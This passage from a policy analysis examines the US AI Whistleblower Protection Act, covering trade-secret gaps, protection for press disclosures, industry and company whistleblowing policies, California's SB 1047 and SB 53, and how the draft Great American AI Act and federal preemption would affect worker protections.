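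Broken safety promises raise a similar problem. Suppose the company's internal rules require eight weeks of testing before a release, but it gives the engineer's team one, and she reports this to a federal agency. Breaking an internal rule is not in itself a violation of federal law, and a short test does not show that the model is dangerous. Luskin would expand the definition of an AI violation to include a company's failure to follow its own safety and security protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. Employees described the testing to the press, so the broader definition alone would not have protected them.

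Employers could object that a company with demanding rules would face more protected reports than one with none. Some companies might make their rules vaguer in response. But California already limits that option for the largest developers by requiring them to publish safety frameworks and follow them. If the bill also covered violations of state law, it would protect reports of many broken promises. The Great American AI Act would create a similar federal duty, and breaking it would count as an AI violation under the bill's present wording. Luskin's proposal would make the most difference for unpublished rules and smaller companies.

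Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal or who help a colleague make a report. The bill already protects people who assist an official investigation, but it might not cover a colleague who helped the engineer put together her test results before any investigation began.

### Trade secrets

The company would probably call the engineer's test results confidential, and might call them a trade secret. LawAI explains that wrongfully disclosing a trade secret is illegal under state and federal law, and an employee who does so may face a lawsuit or criminal charges. The bill has no clause on trade secrets.

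Bullock and Arnold approve of the bill's limits on who may receive a report and how serious the danger must be, partly because they worry about disgruntled employees. LawAI adds that if the law were too broad, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them, which would reduce the incentive to invest in research. The limit on recipients addresses both worries, because an engineer who gave the weights to a rival could not use the bill to defend herself.

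The bill is less clear about a whistleblower who gives a trade secret to Congress. It forbids retaliation for a "lawful act" of providing information. If trade secret law prohibited the disclosure, the company could argue that the act was not lawful and therefore not protected. The bill's ban on contractual waivers might not help, because a trade secret claim can rest on a statute as well as an NDA.

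Congress created an exception for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Section 1833(b) of title 18 gives immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer would have this immunity if she suspected her company of lying to investors about the tests, even if she was wrong. LawAI reads the immunity as limited to legal violations, and the wording supports that. On that reading, the immunity does not cover a worker who reports a danger without suspecting anything illegal.

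The bill would call a failure to respond to danger an "AI violation", but it would prohibit only retaliation against the person who reports the failure. A company that ignored a lawful danger would still have broken no law, so a report about it would fall outside the 2016 immunity. In the worst case, the engineer would lose her protection in the situation the bill is meant to cover.

A court might well avoid that result. The bill is plainly meant to cover reports of dangers that break no law, and judges could interpret "lawful act" to fit that purpose. The phrase also appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that law protects reports of suspected violations, which the 2016 immunity already covers. Criminal charges seem unlikely, because the main federal offence requires intent to give an economic benefit to someone other than the secret's owner. The engineer might also be able to describe the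 danger without disclosing a secret. A congressional committee needs to know that the model can attack a power grid, but it may not need the prompts that make it do so.

She would still have to decide whether to report before any court had ruled, and the threat of a lawsuit might stop her. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of AI violations. Gitau and colleagues do not propose this, although it would address the same fear of lawsuits as their rule on NDAs.

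Companies might reply that the bill doesn't require reports to be confidential and lets workers go to any member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say in debate, so a member could read a company's secret aloud on the floor. LawAI suggests that if trade secrets are a concern, Congress could protect reports of danger only when they go to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. A single office would be easier to secure, but a hostile administration could close it or ignore the reports it received.

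### Telling a newspaper

If the engineer gave the same cyberattack results to a newspaper, the bill would not protect her, even if she had already told an agency and it had done nothing. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure as a last resort. A worker could go public if she had reported through the normal channels and no one had taken adequate action within a reasonable time. She could also go public if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that using those channels would be futile, provoke retaliation or lead to evidence being concealed. Their proposal excludes classified information.

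They describe a right for employees to go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, although other countries protect some such disclosures. But federal employees already have some protection when they speak to the press, under the law that supplied the bill's standard for dangers. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights. The bill protects disclosures to a narrower range of recipients than the federal employees' law does.

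The main objection to the proposal is that it could expose confidential information. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from the protected disclosures but not trade secrets, which a company can't make secret again after a newspaper has printed them. LawAI also warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. The engineer's full test results, for example, might show readers how to make the model carry out an attack.

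The objection is weakest when a worker has already gone to the government and waited. It is much stronger when she goes straight to a newspaper because she expects officials to do nothing. By the time a court judged whether that expectation was reasonable, the information would already be public. Congress could protect a worker who tells the public that a danger exists and that officials have ignored it, without protecting the release of trade secrets or technical instructions. Even this narrower protection would loosen the limit on who can receive disclosures, which Bullock and Arnold approve of.

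## How industry has responded, and the dispute over state laws

Companies would suffer most of the harm if a worker disclosed a trade secret, but no AI developer or trade group appears to have publicly endorsed or opposed the bill by name. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry, though they warned that critics might speak up within weeks. As of December 2026, none seems to have done so publicly.

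A company's silence on the bill doesn't show that it supports it. A company that disliked the bill had little reason to criticize it publicly while it was stuck in committee, and opposing whistleblower protections looks bad. Companies can also lobby in private. Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose which bills they worked on, but not which side they took.

Industry statements about other AI policies are weak evidence of positions on the bill. NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, told the White House science office that it favoured a "light-touch national framework" for AI. A group with that view could support or oppose the bill, which sets no safety standards.

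There is some evidence that AI companies have privately opposed similar measures. According to The Information, a technology news site, several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets might get out. This doesn't establish that any of them lobbied against the bill, but the same argument would apply to it because it has no clause on trade secrets.

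Lawyers for employers have discussed the bill more openly. In a June 2025 alert to clients, the law firm Fisher Phillips did not oppose the bill, and it invited clients to hear Jay Obernolte, the bill's House sponsor, speak at its AI conference that July.

### What companies accepted in California

Companies have said more about two California measures with whistleblower provisions. AI companies widely opposed the first, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic eventually backed it but criticised its whistleblower protections in its letter of support, according to Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* That criticism is the clearest sign that a leading developer had reservations about this kind of protection, although it concerned a different bill.

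The second measure, SB 53, met much less resistance. The Consumer Technology Association and some other trade groups opposed it, but no individual AI company openly did. Anthropic endorsed it and listed the whistleblower protections among the law's main requirements, including protection for reports of "specific and substantial dangers" arising from catastrophic risk. Anthropic has therefore publicly accepted that a worker may deserve protection even if what they report is not a crime, at least when the danger is catastrophic.

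Bullock and Arnold also cite favourable reactions to SB 53 from Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Both are generally wary of AI regulation, so their approval suggests that whistleblower protections can appeal to people who oppose stricter rules. But they were reacting to a draft of the bill, and neither spoke for an AI developer.

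California's legislators later narrowed that draft. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of workers who qualified and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. It is unclear who asked for the changes. According to Transformer, SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047 did and sets a higher threshold for the information a worker may disclose.

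The bill is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 in whom it protects and what they can report. It would cover contractors and employees in any job, and they could report dangers much less severe than a catastrophe. A company that accepted SB 53 might still object to the bill.

### Company whistleblowing policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have also responded with their own policies. After whistleblowers complained about its NDAs in 2024, OpenAI said its policy already protected employees who raised issues with federal and state authorities, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI published the policy that October.

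Transformer found that the published policy was general and gave few specific guarantees to workers who used it. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute, so a worker might reasonably hesitate to confide in them. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them, but OpenAI had not committed to doing so.

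Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy when the Transformer article appeared. OpenAI has since updated its policy, and The Information's headline presents the new version as better than Anthropic's.

Even a good policy would not replace the bill, because a company writes and interprets its own policy and can usually change it. A worker fired in violation of a policy has no guaranteed right to double back pay or a jury trial. But a policy can create a reporting channel, such as an anonymous hotline, which the bill would not require. The bill would protect a worker who tells a supervisor about a danger, but it would not make the company tell workers about their rights.

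Other companies have been less receptive. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish such policies.

Meta has also used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting *Careless People*, her book about the company. The bill would not have helped her promote it, because it bans forced arbitration only for claims under the bill and doesn't protect disclosures to the general public.

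### Obernolte and the push to override state laws

The bill has become part of a larger argument about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. When Obernolte introduced the House bill in May 2025, he was also, according to Bullock and Arnold, the driving force behind a provision in the Republican budget package to stop states from regulating AI.

That provision began as a ten-year ban and shrank to five years during negotiations. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Donald Trump revived the idea in November, when he called for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state ones, and a month later he signed an executive order aimed at creating one (WLF, 2026). WLF, a legal foundation that favours free enterprise, expects that Congress will need a bipartisan compromise to override state laws.

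That need makes whistleblower protection useful in negotiations. Democrats and Republicans both sponsor the bill, so supporters of preemption could offer its provisions to win votes for a package that many Democrats would otherwise reject.

Obernolte's support for one set of federal AI rules is compatible with wanting workers to be able to report companies that break them. On June 4, 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combines the two positions. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act among more than ten existing bills that the draft incorporates.

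### What the draft Act keeps and leaves out

The draft incorporates the bill's remedies but only part of its protection. Both texts use the term "AI violation", but the draft limits it to breaches of federal law or regulations, while the bill also covers failure to respond to a danger.

| | The bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees, independent contractors |
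| Breaches of federal law connected with AI | Protected | Protected |
| Serious dangers that break no law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not protected |
| Security lapses that break no law | Protected | Not protected |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | The same |
| State AI laws | Left in place | Overridden for three years if they specifically regulate model development |

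Accounts of the draft differ on which employers it covers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would stop frontier AI companies from retaliating. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* says the protection would extend to workers at any employer. The second reading better matches the bill the draft is based on, which also covers nearly every employer.

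It is also unclear whether a worker could safely report inside the company. Fisher Phillips lists only outside recipients: regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and Congress. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft also protects internal reports. If Fisher Phillips is right, a worker who told her manager about a violation could lose her job before she had made a protected report.

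The missing security provision would matter less at the largest companies. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect model weights. If a company promised to restrict access to its weights and then let hundreds of contractors open them, it would probably break federal law. The draft would protect a worker who reported this, but it might not protect one who reported the same thing at a smaller developer, which would have no such duty.

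The danger provision is harder to replace. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would create a confidential system for companies and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Because an incident can happen without anyone breaking the law, the draft would not protect every worker who reported one.

Suppose an engineer responsible for safety testing at a large California developer finds that an unreleased model could help someone kill hundreds of people. SB 53 protects her if she reports this to the state's attorney general. Under the draft, she would be protected only if she reasonably believed that the company had also broken federal law. She could reasonably believe this if the company had ignored a step in its published plan, but not if it had followed a bad plan.

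### Whether SB 53 would survive

The engineer might keep her existing protection if the draft left SB 53 in force, but it seems unlikely to. The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and it defines development as what a developer does before deployment. DLA Piper says this language could override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the main state laws on frontier AI. Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect those three laws most.

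Trahan's office prefers to say the draft would "federalize" these laws, because it would turn their requirements into national standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would not override the state laws, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording.

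SB 53's whistleblower section might be more likely to survive than the rest of the law, because a lawyer could argue that it regulates how companies treat employees and so falls under the draft's exception for labor laws. But that exception is for labor laws that apply generally, and SB 53's section applies only to AI developers. California's general whistleblower statute would survive more easily, but it covers only reports of violations of law.

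If the draft did override the section, contractors in California would gain federal protection, and anyone who won a case could receive double back pay. But workers would lose SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California and Illinois laws also require companies to tell workers about their rights and provide a reasonable process for anonymous internal reports. California workers would lose both requirements. The bill lacks them too, so adding all of its text to the draft would restore only the protection for reports of danger.

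### The objection to a trade

Several of the bill's supporters had rejected such a trade six months before the draft appeared. On December 2, 2025, ten organisations and seven individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Their letter, published by Transparency International U.S., urged Congress to pass the bill and opposed any deal that exchanged it for preemption. The individuals included Kokotajlo, Hilton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The organisations included all five whistleblower support groups that had endorsed the bill in June 2025.

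The letter's signatories argued that preemption would harm whistleblowers in three ways, leaving workers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". It would remove state safety rules, which define much of what a worker can report. It would weaken state laws that protect people who report breaches of those rules, including a principle in 47 states that bars employers from firing someone for reporting a violation of public policy. And it would remove SB 53's protection for workers who report catastrophic risks where no law has been broken.

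This is a strong argument about state whistleblower protections, but it applies less to the bill. The bill does not cover breaches of state AI laws in themselves, an omission that Gitau and colleagues want to correct, so removing those laws would barely reduce its protection. A worker could still report a substantial and specific danger even if no state regulated AI.

The signatories have a better argument about what happens after a report. Workers take a serious risk when they report a danger, and may do so only if someone can act on the information. New York's portal for AI workers accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. But if Congress had overridden the state's rules for AI developers without replacing them, the attorney general might receive a convincing report and have no law to enforce.

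One of the letter's examples falls outside the bill. It concerns internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. The guidelines became public after someone gave documents to the press.

The letter also accuses the companies that want preemption of consistently opposing federal legislation. It doesn't name them, and none appears to have publicly opposed this bill. The signatories say that if supporters of preemption wanted clear rules, they would pair it with strong federal protections. The draft Act partly does that.

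### The case for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan argue that a patchwork of state laws leaves people unequally protected. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they describe many state efforts as serious work but say that AI's risks do not stop at state lines. Developers build the most advanced systems in one state, and people use them in all 50. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds an economic argument from the draft's supporters, that consistent rules would help innovation.

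The sponsors can also reply to the claim that preemption would leave workers with nothing to report. The draft would replace the state rules it overrides with federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire independent auditors, and a worker could report a breach of any of them. State attorneys general could help enforce the standard, and companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Product liability claims and laws on how people use AI would stay in place.

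The override would also end after three years, and states could then regulate AI development again. According to DLA Piper, the draft's rules on transparency and audits would expire at the same time. The firm doesn't list the whistleblower section among the provisions that expire, so workers might keep their federal protection.

This addresses much of the December letter, which was about preemption without federal standards, but not the objection about dangers that break no law. A national standard could protect people who report such dangers, and the sponsors asked for comments on the draft before formally introducing it, Roll Call reported.

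The argument for uniform rules is also weaker for retaliation than for most other subjects. A developer might struggle to meet three states' different deadlines for reporting an incident, but it could comply with every state's ban on retaliation by not retaliating. Workers in states with weak laws need federal protection, and the bill would provide it without overriding stronger laws elsewhere. Congress could therefore pass the bill whatever it decided about preemption, and the two are linked mostly by the need to win votes.

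### Opposition to the draft and the Senate talks

Several of the bill's supporters objected to the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which also endorsed the bill, made the same objection in the Washington Examiner. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

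ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that some in industry also opposed the draft, and that many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House. The draft would impose audits and fines on developers, so this opposition is not evidence that the same companies object to protecting whistleblowers.

By September the Senate was negotiating a different package. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It is unclear whether the package includes any protection for whistleblowers.

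On September 16 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders about the negotiations, in a letter that ARI (2026) published. The signatories asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules as the minimum for a federal law. They mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", although two of the signatories, ARI and Encode AI, had endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the year before.
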